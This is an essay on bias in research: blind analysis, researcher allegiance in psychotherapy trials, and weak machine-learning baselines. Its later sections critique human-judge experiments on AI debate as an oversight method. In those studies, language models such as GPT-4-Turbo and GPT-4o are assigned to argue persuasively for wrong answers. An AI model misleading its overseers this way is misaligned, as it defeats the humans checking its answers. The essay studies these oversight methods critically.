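After the scoring, the analyst has to decide which participants to exclude, which outcome to treat as the main one and when to stop collecting data. If debate has no effect, a team that runs one test at the usual 5% threshold will find a false difference 5% of the time. If the team tests after every 40 judges, up to 200, and stops as soon as the difference is significant, it will find one about 14% of the time. Measuring three unrelated outcomes and reporting whichever is significant also gives about 14%, and a team could do both while believing that it was being careful.

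Analysts disagree even when nobody is pushing for a particular answer. In *Many hands make tight work* (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2015), 29 research teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant link and nine didn't. The estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a strong effect. A single analyst who tried several of these methods and could see the results could have chosen among very different answers.

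### Blind analysis

Blind analysis hides the results until the analyst has made these choices. It is common in nuclear and particle physics. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman see at least circumstantial evidence that experimenters' preconceptions affected earlier measurements. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) proposed using blind analysis more widely.

Blind analysis needs at least two people, according to *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post by psychologists on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. A data manager alters the data, and an analyst uses the altered version to plan the analysis. The manager then supplies the real data, and the analyst runs the finished plan.

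Renaming the formats X and Y is a weak form of blind analysis, because an analyst who sees X at 75% and Y at 65% will guess that X is debate. *Blind Regression Analysis*, a student thesis from Leiden University, covers two stronger methods: scrambling the outcome scores and adding a hidden bias to the estimates.

A hidden offset conceals the size of an effect but not how an analysis choice changes it. In the invented study, debate led by 8 points without the three fast judges and by 10 with them. If the manager secretly subtracted 6 from every estimate, the analyst would see 2 and 4, and would still know that keeping the judges helped debate. Hidden offsets are more useful in physics, where a common worry is that researchers will stop checking once they get the number they expect.

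Scrambling works better for a comparison the team wants to win. For each judge, the manager tosses a coin and swaps the debate and consultancy scores if it lands heads. The average difference is then zero apart from chance, so the analyst can't tell which way removing the three fast judges would move the real result. The analyst can still see how quickly each judge finished and how widely the scores vary, which is enough to decide on exclusions.

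Blind analysis also changes when people look for mistakes. Researchers tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them, but not when it pleases them. The invented team had little reason to question its 10-point lead, so it never found the bug that made answer A correct in 70% of debates. Under the definition Christensen quotes from MacCoun and Perlmutter's article, all debugging must be finished before the experimenter learns the results.

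MacCoun and Perlmutter describe two obstacles. It can be hard to alter the data while keeping the features the analyst needs. For instance, swapping a judge's two scores also scrambles any practice effect between the first and second halves of the session. Researchers also have little incentive to adopt a method that makes it harder to get the result they want.

*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers, 2023) describes an experiment in which psychologists had 120 teams answer the same questions about religion and well-being from one data set. Some teams preregistered their analysis and others developed it on an altered copy of the data. The experiment compared how efficient and convenient the teams found the two methods. It did not test which one better prevents bias, a question MacCoun and Perlmutter want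 researchers to settle by experiment.

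## Researcher allegiance

Blind scoring and blind analysis protect a study only once it has data. By then the team has chosen the comparison condition, written its instructions and decided what to measure. A team that wants its technique to do well can unintentionally bias all of these choices in the technique's favor. Psychotherapy researchers have argued about this problem since the 1970s. Many of them invented one of the therapies they compare, and they can't run double-blind trials because a therapist has to know which therapy to deliver.

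### Scoring a commitment

The usual way to measure allegiance is to look for signs of it in the researchers' own papers. *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?* (Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues, 2013) scored allegiance to each treatment in a trial on a scale from 0 to 3, using criteria adapted from an earlier review.

| Score | Typical signs in the paper |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions the treatment without evidence that it works |
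| 1 | Cites mixed evidence, or predicts that only some patients will benefit |
| 2 | Cites evidence that the treatment works and briefly explains why |
| 3 | Cites evidence that it beats another treatment, argues that it should win here, or has an author who developed it |

The raters then subtracted the lowest score in the trial from each of the other scores. In the invented debate study, debate would get a 3 because the team developed it. If the paper only mentioned consultancy, consultancy would get a 0, and the team's relative allegiance to debate would be 3.

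Raters agree well on these scores, but a paper earns points for citing evidence that a treatment works, so a researcher with no stake in the treatment can look committed to it just by citing that evidence. In *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999) also collected allegiance ratings from colleagues who knew each researcher well and from the researchers themselves. These two sets of ratings agreed only moderately.

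### How closely allegiance tracks results

Luborsky and colleagues applied all three measures to 29 treatment comparisons. Each measure was related to how well the treatments did, and together they explained 69% of the variance in outcomes. Overfitting can't account for much of that, since three random variables would explain about 11% of the variance among 29 studies. A bigger worry is that people rated allegiance after the studies had ended, so they may have known which treatment did better. A researcher whose therapy did worse might remember being less attached to it than they were.

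Later estimates are much lower. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome, or about 7% of the variance, a tenth of the 1999 figure. The correlation held across different treatments, patients and ways of measuring allegiance, but it depended on the reviewers' own allegiance to the idea that allegiance causes bias. According to the blog post *allegiance effects* (2016), reviewers who believed in the effect were more likely to find it.

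Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, had two people code each trial's allegiance without looking at its results. They compared allegiant and non-allegiant trials within 30 meta-analyses, which covered 240 trials of a therapy against a control such as a waiting list or usual care. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in the allegiant trials (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66). If half the patients in the control group recover and a team with no allegiance finds that 60% recover with the therapy, an allegiant team would typically find about 66%.

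The results varied a lot around that average. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the non-allegiant trials had the better results, and for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied treatment, the ratio was only 1.07. The ratio was much larger, 2.39, in trials in which an author had developed the therapy and had also trained or supervised the therapists. That estimate comes from six meta-analyses, and its interval runs from 1.15 to 4.99, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

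The National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance* summarises a companion study in which Dragioti and colleagues rated 1,198 psychotherapy trials. They classed about 66% as showing researcher allegiance and 12% as not showing it, and couldn't tell for the rest.

### From a preference to a better result

Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues, in *Biases in research*, discuss several published trials that suggest how a researcher's preference gets into the data, which a correlation doesn't explain. One trial compared cognitive therapy with a supportive therapy for borderline personality disorder. The same therapists delivered both, and all of them held a diploma in cognitive behavioural therapy. They had three two-day workshops on cognitive therapy and ten hours of role-play on the supportive therapy.

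The main outcome did not differ significantly between the two therapies. The researchers also ran 39 tests on secondary outcomes, of which six favoured cognitive therapy, and their conclusion highlighted its advantages. If the therapies were equally good, we would expect about one of the 39 tests to favour cognitive therapy by chance. Six suggests more than chance, but the tests covered the same patients at three points in time, so several of the six could arise simply because the cognitive therapy group happened to include patients who would have done better anyway.

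In another trial, for adolescents with post-traumatic stress disorder, the comparison condition was psychodynamic therapy, which explores inner conflicts. The therapists were told not to address the trauma directly, although existing versions of psychodynamic therapy for trauma do focus on it. Leichsenring and colleagues point out that checking whether therapists followed the manual wouldn't catch this, because the fault is in the manual. Even a placebo can be weak by design. An older meta-analysis that they cite looked at studies of a method invented by the psychologist Donald Meichenbaum. In the studies Meichenbaum ran himself, the method did better and the placebo did worse than in studies run by others.

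Leichsenring and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how common such faults are. The faults are also easier to spot in hindsight, and a critic with a rival allegiance will spot different ones.

Using the same therapists for both conditions removes differences in skill between two sets of staff, but it doesn't remove the therapists' own preferences. Falkenström and colleagues examined 39 trials with this design and found that 67% never mentioned therapists' preferences and only one measured them. Researcher allegiance strongly predicted results in the trials that didn't control for these preferences, but not in those that did. Only six trials reported any such control, so this difference is uncertain.

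A research team's preference can also affect how it writes up its results. *Allegiance Effects in Assessment* (Lilienfeld and Jones, 2008) cites a study of medical trials in which about 20% of outcomes went unreported, and the missing ones were about twice as likely to be non-significant as significant. Some of the researchers insisted that they had reported everything, but in 32% of those cases, the paper's methods section listed an outcome that was missing from the results.

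### Perhaps researchers favour what works

All of this evidence can be explained without bias. Therapists who see a treatment succeed will come to believe in it, train in it and run trials of it. If their belief is correct, the treatment will do better in those trials, and allegiance will predict the results without having influenced them. Similarly, a team that pilots six oversight techniques and spends the next year on the best one will be committed to it for a good reason. Discounting the team's results because of that commitment would penalise it for choosing well.

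A second version of the objection is that inventors may get better results because they are skilled at using what they invented. Lilienfeld and Jones raise this possibility for psychological tests. They suggest that "investigator effect" might be a better name, since "allegiance effect" implies that we already know the cause.

A clean test of allegiance would randomly assign convictions to researchers. Doyen and colleagues did this on a small scale with their experimenters' expectations, but nobody can randomly assign ten years of commitment to a therapy. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, instead looked only at trials comparing different versions of trauma-focused therapy, which they took to be equally effective. If researchers just favour what works, their preferences should not predict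 the results of these trials. But allegiance explained 12% of the variance in results across 29 comparisons from 20 studies, a correlation of about 0.35.

That counts against the first version of the objection, but less than it might seem, because the results of these trials differed little to begin with and allegiance explained only 12% of that small variation. The test also doesn't rule out the second version, since each team may have delivered its favourite therapy more skilfully. Bruce Wampold, who co-wrote the paper, also has a stake in the question. According to the National Elf Service, he champions the view that all psychotherapies work through the same common factors and that apparent differences between them come from researcher allegiance.

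In *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011) found that in 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress, allegiance was more strongly linked to results where the methods were weaker. This is hard to explain if researchers simply favoured the better treatment, since a real difference between treatments should show up at least as clearly in a well-run trial. Differences in how well the two treatments were conceived also accounted for part of the link, which fits the accounts of weakened comparison therapies.

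Dragioti and colleagues' results only partly agree. Allegiance made no difference on average in trials that checked whether therapists delivered the treatment properly (a ratio of 0.99), while the ratio was 1.54 in trials that didn't check. But the intervals for the two ratios overlap a great deal, and the researchers found no clear pattern when they sorted trials by overall quality.

Some studies that tested for allegiance effects found little evidence of them. In *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*, Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011) compared three treatments for binge eating at several sites whose lead investigators had different allegiances. The relative success of the treatments didn't differ detectably between sites. They concluded that the bias need not occur when a trial is well controlled and the therapists are properly trained.

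Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, expected allegiance to rival approaches to explain why humanistic therapy, which relies heavily on an empathic relationship with the client, performed poorly. They found a significant effect on only two of five outcomes and report no clear evidence overall. In studies whose authors favoured a rival therapy, the rival outperformed humanistic therapy by 0.32 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.37 at follow-up, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 in the other studies. The difference between the two groups of studies was about 0.2 at both points, but it was significant only at follow-up (p = 0.044, against p = 0.144 at the end of treatment). With about 50 studies, this looks more like an imprecise measurement than a demonstration that allegiance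 doesn't matter.

Goldberg and Tucker's *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders* found a pattern closer to that in the earlier reviews. Across 60 comparisons, mindfulness treatments did slightly better than other treatments, but there was no evidence of an advantage when the researchers had no allegiance or a balanced one.

Researcher allegiance probably affects results in some trials and not in others, and no one has established the size of the effect. In *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, Berman and Reich (2010) distinguish between allegiance as a potential confound and as a proven cause. Even a potential confound matters, because readers can't tell from a favourable result whether the treatment or the team produced it.

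### Replications with and without the original authors

Another way to look for the influence of a researcher's stake is to see whether a result holds when other people repeat the study. Makel and colleagues (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched the full publication history of 100 psychology journals and estimated that 1.07% of articles were replications. Most replications succeeded, but they were significantly less likely to when none of the original authors took part.

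The original authors may have known details of the procedure that the paper left out. They may have repeated their own mistakes, or left failed replications unpublished. Makel and colleagues' comparison can't separate these explanations, because nobody decided at random who would repeat which study.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tried to test by experiment whether the original authors' help affects the result of a replication. Seventeen laboratories repeated a classic study in which reminders of death made people defend their worldview more strongly. Some laboratories had the original authors' help in designing the replication and others didn't. The effect didn't appear in either case, among 1,550 participants in total, so the experiment couldn't show whether their help mattered. A reanalysis from Bayesian Spectacles, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, also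 found evidence against the effect in most of the ways it analysed the data.

Lakens (2022) notes that several other replications involving the original authors found no effect large enough to matter, so people with a stake in the result don't always get the one they want. They may have few chances to influence the result in large projects where many laboratories follow an agreed protocol.

### Badly tuned baselines in machine learning

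Machine learning has a problem similar to that of the therapist with ten hours of training. A new method has to beat a *baseline*, usually an existing method, and both have adjustable settings, such as how quickly the model learns. The inventors of the new method usually choose the baseline's settings.

*Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) provides the most direct evidence that this matters. It tuned a standard baseline for classifying images from small data sets, which was then about 12, 6 and 18 percentage points more accurate than the baselines in earlier papers with similar set-ups. The new methods proposed in those papers improved far less when re-tested, presumably because their inventors had already tuned them. *FairPrep* (2019) describes the same imbalance in a study of methods for making algorithms fairer, which tuned those methods but left the underlying algorithms on their default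 settings.

Weak baselines are common in some fields. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the papers it analysed included at least one baseline result significantly worse than a figure already published for the same method. The rate was lower for a set of benchmarks with a maintained leaderboard, where anyone can look up the best result. This suggests that some weak baselines reflect carelessness more than allegiance, because the researchers didn't know about the better figure.

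McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, also blame a mixture of causes. They studied papers claiming that machine learning solves certain equations of physics faster than standard numerical methods. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), they found weak baselines in 60 of 76 papers. They attribute some of the problem to machine learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods, and some to flexible research choices combined with a preference for positive results.

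The problem is worse in some areas than others. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026), an audit of software that designs physical structures, found that 8 of 28 speed claims compared solutions of unequal quality. It found no inefficient baselines, but the audited papers often gave too little information to judge. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington (2026) had a language model build simple baselines for 36 tasks from studies in leading scientific journals. On 12 of the tasks, the typical simple baseline did at least as well as the published deep learning model.

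*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs that methods do better when tested by the researchers who proposed them. SMOTE creates artificial examples of a rare category so that a model can learn to recognise it, and researchers have proposed dozens of improvements. In the papers that introduced these improvements, the new methods beat SMOTE in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Independent studies found that the gains shrink with strong models and a tuned threshold for assigning an example to the rare category. However, new methods should win fairly often because people tend to publish improvements, and the gains may shrink more because of the models and thresholds than because of who ran the tests.

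Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tested pairs of rival methods, each on the study design that the other's inventors had used. Three of the four methods did worse on the rival's design, mainly because the data sets were different. In one pair, both methods sort cancer patients into subtypes. One team had used 34 data sets and three competitors, and the other had used ten data sets and nine competitors. The teams had only one competitor in common, and they ran it with different settings. Nießl and colleagues caution that inventors may choose familiar data because the method was made for it, so a drop in performance isn't proof of favouritism. The sample of four methods is also tiny, partly because so few papers came with code that still ran.

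Boulesteix and colleagues argue in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) for studies by people who have no new method to promote and who choose the data, methods and criteria rationally. These comparisons support their case. In their view, neutrality is a matter of degree, and someone who published a competing method six months ago is less neutral than a consultant who has used several of the methods for years.

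### When the inventors run the human study

The machine learning evidence comes from computer benchmarks and the psychotherapy evidence from patients, so neither measures what happens when the inventors of a safety technique test it on human judges. Unequal tuning carries over most directly, because researchers can tune the prompt for an AI debater or consultant as they would any other setting.

A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose different versions of an adviser's instructions vary in quality, so that judges' accuracy differs between them with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The team in the invented study wrote one version for the consultant and seven for the debaters (the original and six rewrites). If it kept the best of the seven, then

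expected head start = *σ* × (*m*₇ − *m*₁)

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *m*ₖ is how far the best of *k* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. One draw is average on average, so *m*₁ is 0, while *m*₇ is about 1.35. Debate therefore starts with an advantage of 2.7 points. If the team had written just three versions for the consultant, *m*₃ would be 0.85 and the head start would shrink to 1 point, so most of the unfairness would disappear for two extra afternoons of work.

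The calculation assumes that the team can tell which version is best, and small pilots often can't show that. But each rewrite probably builds on the last instead of being a fresh random draw, which would make the head start larger. Blinding the judges and raters wouldn't remove the head start. The judges really are more accurate with that debate prompt than with that consultancy prompt, but it's a mistake to credit the difference to debate.

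The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. Consultancy is designed to be a worst case, so a technique that beats it may be no better than the help a person would otherwise get, just as a therapy can beat a waiting list without beating another therapy.

The argument about the interface and the judges rests on analogy. A team that watches pilot judges struggle with the debate page will fix it, but may never watch anyone use the other page. The team may also recruit careful readers, or even its own members, after finding that an ordinary online panel skims the transcripts. Choosing careful readers isn't a bias if the team claims only that debate helps careful readers, but titles tend to omit that qualification. The 2.39 that Dragioti and colleagues found for therapy developers who also trained or supervised the therapists comes closest to measuring the effect of giving one team this much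 control, but it would be rash to apply the number to debate.

A team could at least record how many versions of each condition it tried, how many pilot judges saw each version, and who decided when to stop. It could also give the job of writing the consultant's prompt to a researcher who expects consultancy to win.

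## Debate experiments with human judges

In 2022, a group based mostly at New York University (NYU) published two tests of whether debate helps human judges, and debate didn't help in either. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Freelance writers argued for the right or the wrong answer to each question and picked one to three short extracts from the story as evidence. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers. They could look at the whole story for only 90 seconds.

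Workers saw the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with the extracts and arguments, depending on the condition. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the extracts but no arguments. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, for example, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments.

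This study controlled for order effects better than some later studies did. Each worker went through the conditions in a random, counterbalanced order, and no worker judged the same question in two conditions. The counterbalancing mattered because workers' accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points with practice in every condition.

Workers could see whether they had arguments to read, and they knew that one of the two supported a wrong answer. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. They were about as accurate as the workers who used the arguments.

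The group's second study tested whether debate needs rebuttals. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired new writers to attack the original arguments. They ran a pilot with 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best. Judges now had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain if they were unsure. These are the results after judges had seen the material from both rounds:

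| Incentive to abstain | Arguments shown? | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference, though a study of 16 judges could easily miss an effect of a few points. Partway through the study, the researchers strengthened the incentive to abstain after finding that judges were overconfident, so the last two rows come from judges with more practice. The researchers don't report the order in which judges saw the two conditions.

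### Why the same group later found a benefit

Samuel Bowman of NYU co-wrote the two papers with null results and the positive studies that followed in 2023 and 2024, and several of his co-authors also worked on more than one of these papers. The group stated its null results in the papers' titles, which counts against the simplest suspicion about researcher allegiance, that researchers hide the failures of a technique they favor. But the group also redesigned the experiment after each failure, which is a sensible way to develop a technique but gives more chances of a positive result.

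Michael and colleagues, who ran the 2023 study, suggest three reasons debate worked this time. Debaters had to defend their claims for as long as the judge wanted, judges could ask questions, and judges could no longer skim the story for themselves.

The comparison condition had also changed, which may matter just as much. The baseline in 2022 was extracts from the story without arguments, whereas in 2023 it was consultancy, a deliberate worst case. Debate could therefore do worse than the baseline in 2022 and better in 2023 even if it was equally helpful both times.

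### Human debaters in 2023

Michael and colleagues had 19 people take turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. The percentages and p-value correspond to 130 correct debates and 71 correct consultancies. If judges had been wrong in one more debate, the same test would have given p = 0.06.

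Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds on average against 4.0. The researchers scored each judge by the formula

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stopped at once and called it 50:50 would score −1. Debates averaged −0.89 and consultancies −1.24, so the average judge would have done better by not consulting at all.

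The experiment controlled well for position. Software randomly assigned the two answers to debaters A and B, who wrote their opening statements at the same time so that neither could frame the question first. After that, A spoke before B, but because the answers were assigned randomly, this didn't systematically favour the right one. The judge saw new speeches only when both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have revealed which debater was dishonest.

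Participants couldn't see one another's names until they had filled in a feedback form after each session. The form asked them to guess who else had taken part. Their guesses would have been a good test of the blinding, but the researchers don't report how often people guessed correctly. The participants worked together for months and wrote in a chatty style, so they may well have recognised one another.

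Six of the paper's seven authors were among the 19 participants, and they both debated and judged. They knew the hypothesis, and their effort could affect the result in ways that anonymity wouldn't prevent. A researcher raises accuracy in debate by working hard as an honest debater and lowers it in consultancy by lying well as a consultant. Repeating the analysis without the authors' sessions would have been a useful check, though having fewer sessions would have widened the interval.

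The authors' stake could also have affected the error analysis. Four of them read the transcript of every case in which a judge with human advisers answered wrongly, and tagged the causes. They could tell from the transcript whether it was a debate or a consultancy. They attributed 52% of the errors in consultancy (13 of 25) to the judge's failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and 46% of the errors in debate (11 of 24) to an honest debater who missed important evidence. From this they argue that more skilled advisers should make debate better and consultancy worse. But the counts are small, and applying a tag like "suboptimal evidence use" takes a good deal of judgement.

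### What the mixed-effects check can fix

The biggest weakness is the timing. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months. Most people had already judged many debates before they judged a consultancy.

This could have biased the result in either direction. General practice at questioning advisers would help judges in the later sessions, which included all the consultancies. But the judges were still new to consultancy, which would favour debate. The team also held feedback sessions that focused on the newer formats, where judges learned to demand more quotations and dishonest consultants learned that they could deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer.

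To check whether a different mix of judges explained the result, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the format while allowing judges to differ in skill:

log-odds of a correct answer = 1.8 + format + judge + judge in that format

The format term is 0 for debate and −0.7 for consultancy. The judge term is higher for people who are better judges overall, and the last term allows each person to be better at one format than the other. For a typical judge, the model predicts accuracy of about 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy. The difference is still significant, but only just (p = 0.0487).

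If the best judges happened to do most of the debates, the simple comparison would overstate the benefit of debate. This model would largely correct that error, but it has no terms for the date, the debaters or the question. If the consultants in July were unusually good liars, or if judges had grown tired of the task, the model's estimate of the effect of consultancy would include those influences.

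Adding the date to the model wouldn't fully solve this, because every session with human advisers before June was a debate. There is no way to tell from those months how well the same judges would have done with consultancy. Comparing only the sessions from June onwards would be fairer, but it would discard data. No statistical adjustment can remove the effect of the authors' own expectations when they played the roles.

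The same study also tried OpenAI's GPT-4-32k as the adviser. Debate had no advantage with this model, as judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The model was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers, and judges did better when the AI consultant was wrong (87%) than when it was right (74%). Judges also learned tricks that worked only on an AI, such as asking for a summary of the whole story, which could reveal the right answer.

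### GPT-4-Turbo debaters and outside judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the stories from judges but used GPT-4-Turbo for all the advisers. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. They were more accurate with debate both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they questioned the advisers themselves (p = 0.048).

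The 953 judgments in the test phase came from 21 people answering the same 47 questions. If a debater misses the best quotation in a story, everyone who reads that transcript is likely to make the same mistake. Tests that treated the judgments as independent would therefore produce p-values that are too low, and even a small correction could raise the p-value of 0.048 above 0.05.

The controls were better than in 2023 in several ways:

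- **Position.** The researchers randomised where each answer appeared and which debater defended it. They also measured the judges' position bias, which was small when people had a transcript and notably larger when they had only the question and the two answers. This fits the idea that position matters most when judges have little else to go on.
- **Balance.** Chance gave some judges more dishonest consultants than others. When comparing judges, the researchers averaged each judge's accuracy with honest consultants and with dishonest ones, so that both counted equally.
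- **Length.** A consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150, so transcripts in both formats had the same limit of 900 words.
- **Sequence.** Judges got no feedback after their training, which limited how much they could learn during the test. They also never saw two questions about the same story.

The judges came from an outside annotation company. The team started with 30 and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their answers. The selection happened before the test and applied to both formats, so it shouldn't favour either, but it means the results come from careful judges. Every judge worked in both formats, so habits could carry over from one to the other. The judges may also have guessed what the study was about, because a feedback form during the pilot phase asked whether debates or consultancies were easier. Of the 16 who replied,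 75% said debates.

Khan and colleagues spent five weeks revising the procedure before the main test, which raises the worry that they polished the technique they favoured. They report what they changed in each pilot and why, which makes this worry easier to assess. They rewrote the debaters' prompts more than once, but they also gave the consultants a new prompt and more computing power. Debate beat consultancy in every pilot that included both, so a single lucky prompt is unlikely to explain the main result. The first such pilot used GPT-4-32k without picking the best of several drafts, so the choice of model doesn't by itself explain why debate had no advantage with AI advisers in 2023.

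When language models were the judges, however, accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants. Picking the best of 16 drafts for both therefore widens the gap between the formats. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what happens when advisers try hard to persuade, but it makes consultancy an even weaker baseline.

Some of debate's apparent advantage over no help may also reflect how hard the questions were. People who saw only the question and answers were right 60% of the time, 28 points below the result for debate, but they were tested in a later experiment with 24 different questions.

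Khan and colleagues found that a language model judge was more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also saw their arguments, which may connect this study with the 2022 failures. In the 2022 single-turn study, people also did best with extracts and no arguments. Of the judges who returned the feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

Perhaps debate works largely because one of the two advisers has a reason to find the quotations that support the truth. A dishonest consultant has no such reason, and this was the most common cause of error in consultancy. An experiment could test this explanation by giving human judges quotations chosen by two opposing advisers, but no arguments.

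### COVID-19 claims, with consultancy first

Fictional stories are useful because judges have no opinions about them, but people who oversee real AI systems will often have strong beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views about the disease, and balanced true and false claims across participants. Judges answered before and after the session.

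The main text presents the two formats side by side. An appendix explains that they took place one after the other:

| | Consultancy (first) | Debate (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 68 | 51 of the same 68 |
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Accuracy before the session | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy after the session | 60.0% | 70.1% |

Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 judges for their "thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning" in the consultancies. The comparison therefore has two problems, either of which could make debate look better than it is.

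The first is the order of the conditions. Judges had completed six or seven consultancies on average, at about 11 minutes each, before they saw a debate, so they had already spent over an hour practising how to question an AI and weigh its sources. They may also have learned useful facts, since the researchers chose claims on topics from each judge's initial survey. On the other hand, boredom could have made them worse at judging the debates.

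The second is selection. People who engage thoughtfully and explain their reasoning well are probably better at spotting weak arguments in any format. The 17 who dropped out counted toward the consultancy score but not the debate score.

The accuracy figures from before the sessions help to show how serious these problems are. The 10.1-point difference between the formats has three parts:

70.1 − 60.0 = (70.1 − 63.2) + (63.2 − 61.4) + (61.4 − 60.0)

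Judges gained 6.9 points during debates and lost 1.4 during consultancies, but those in the debate phase started 1.8 points higher. Subtracting that initial difference reduces debate's advantage to 8.3 points.

The similar starting points make it unlikely that the selected judges knew much more about COVID-19 or got much easier claims. They also suggest that judges didn't learn many relevant facts during the consultancies. But a judge's first answer measures what they believe before reading any arguments, not how well they question an adviser or recognise a misleading citation, which are skills they practised in the consultancies and that the researchers selected for. Two groups that both start at 62% can therefore gain very different amounts from the same debate.

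Nobody knows how large this effect was. In the 2022 single-turn study, practice added about 4 points. The same gain here would account for about half of the remaining 8.3 points, but the tasks are too different for this to be more than an illustration.

Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would largely solve the selection problem but not the sequence problem. An AB/BA crossover that kept the same judges throughout would have largely solved both.

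An imbalance between honest and dishonest consultants can't explain the result. The consultant argued for the right answer in close to half of the sessions (218 of 448), and weighting honest and dishonest consultants equally raises the accuracy of consultancy only from 60.0% to 60.7%.

Consultancy scored low partly because some judges abandoned the right answer. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49.3% finished with it. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise this contrast, but their test of whether the effect of beliefs depended on the format wasn't significant (p = 0.13).

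The study's results with language model judges are some evidence that practice isn't the whole explanation. A model carries nothing over from earlier sessions unless researchers include them in its prompt, and the researchers didn't have to drop any models for careless reasoning. Debate still beat consultancy with every type of model judge they tried. However, models and people may benefit from debate for different reasons.

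### An abandoned pilot and a newer study

Most of the positive evidence comes from questions about stories that a short quotation can settle. NYU researchers also piloted debates about computer code but abandoned them. A pilot can fail for practical reasons unrelated to debate, so this one doesn't count as a null result. But if researchers tend to complete and publish studies on tasks that suit debate, the published record will make debate look more widely useful than it is.

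The models used in the 2023 and 2024 experiments are long out of date, and so is GPT-4o. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because today's models argue much better for both right and wrong answers. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, which used Claude Opus 4.5, is a better guide to current systems. It compared the same people's accuracy on the same questions before and after a debate, so it avoids the selection problem in the COVID-19 study. But the improvement it measured also includes any gain people would have made by thinking for longer or reading the same evidence without a debate.

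### From human judges to model judges

Much debate research now uses language models as judges. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues described judging by a standard model as the conventional approach in earlier oversight studies. One obvious reason is that human judging takes a lot of time. Khan and colleagues needed over a thousand hours of annotators' time for their human experiments, and could use each story only once per person. Their model judges answered 400 questions and judged each debate twice, with the debaters in opposite orders.

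Using model judges removes several of the biases in the human studies. Models don't get tired or carry habits from one session into the next, and researchers don't have to worry that a judge will recognise a colleague's writing or want to be hired again.

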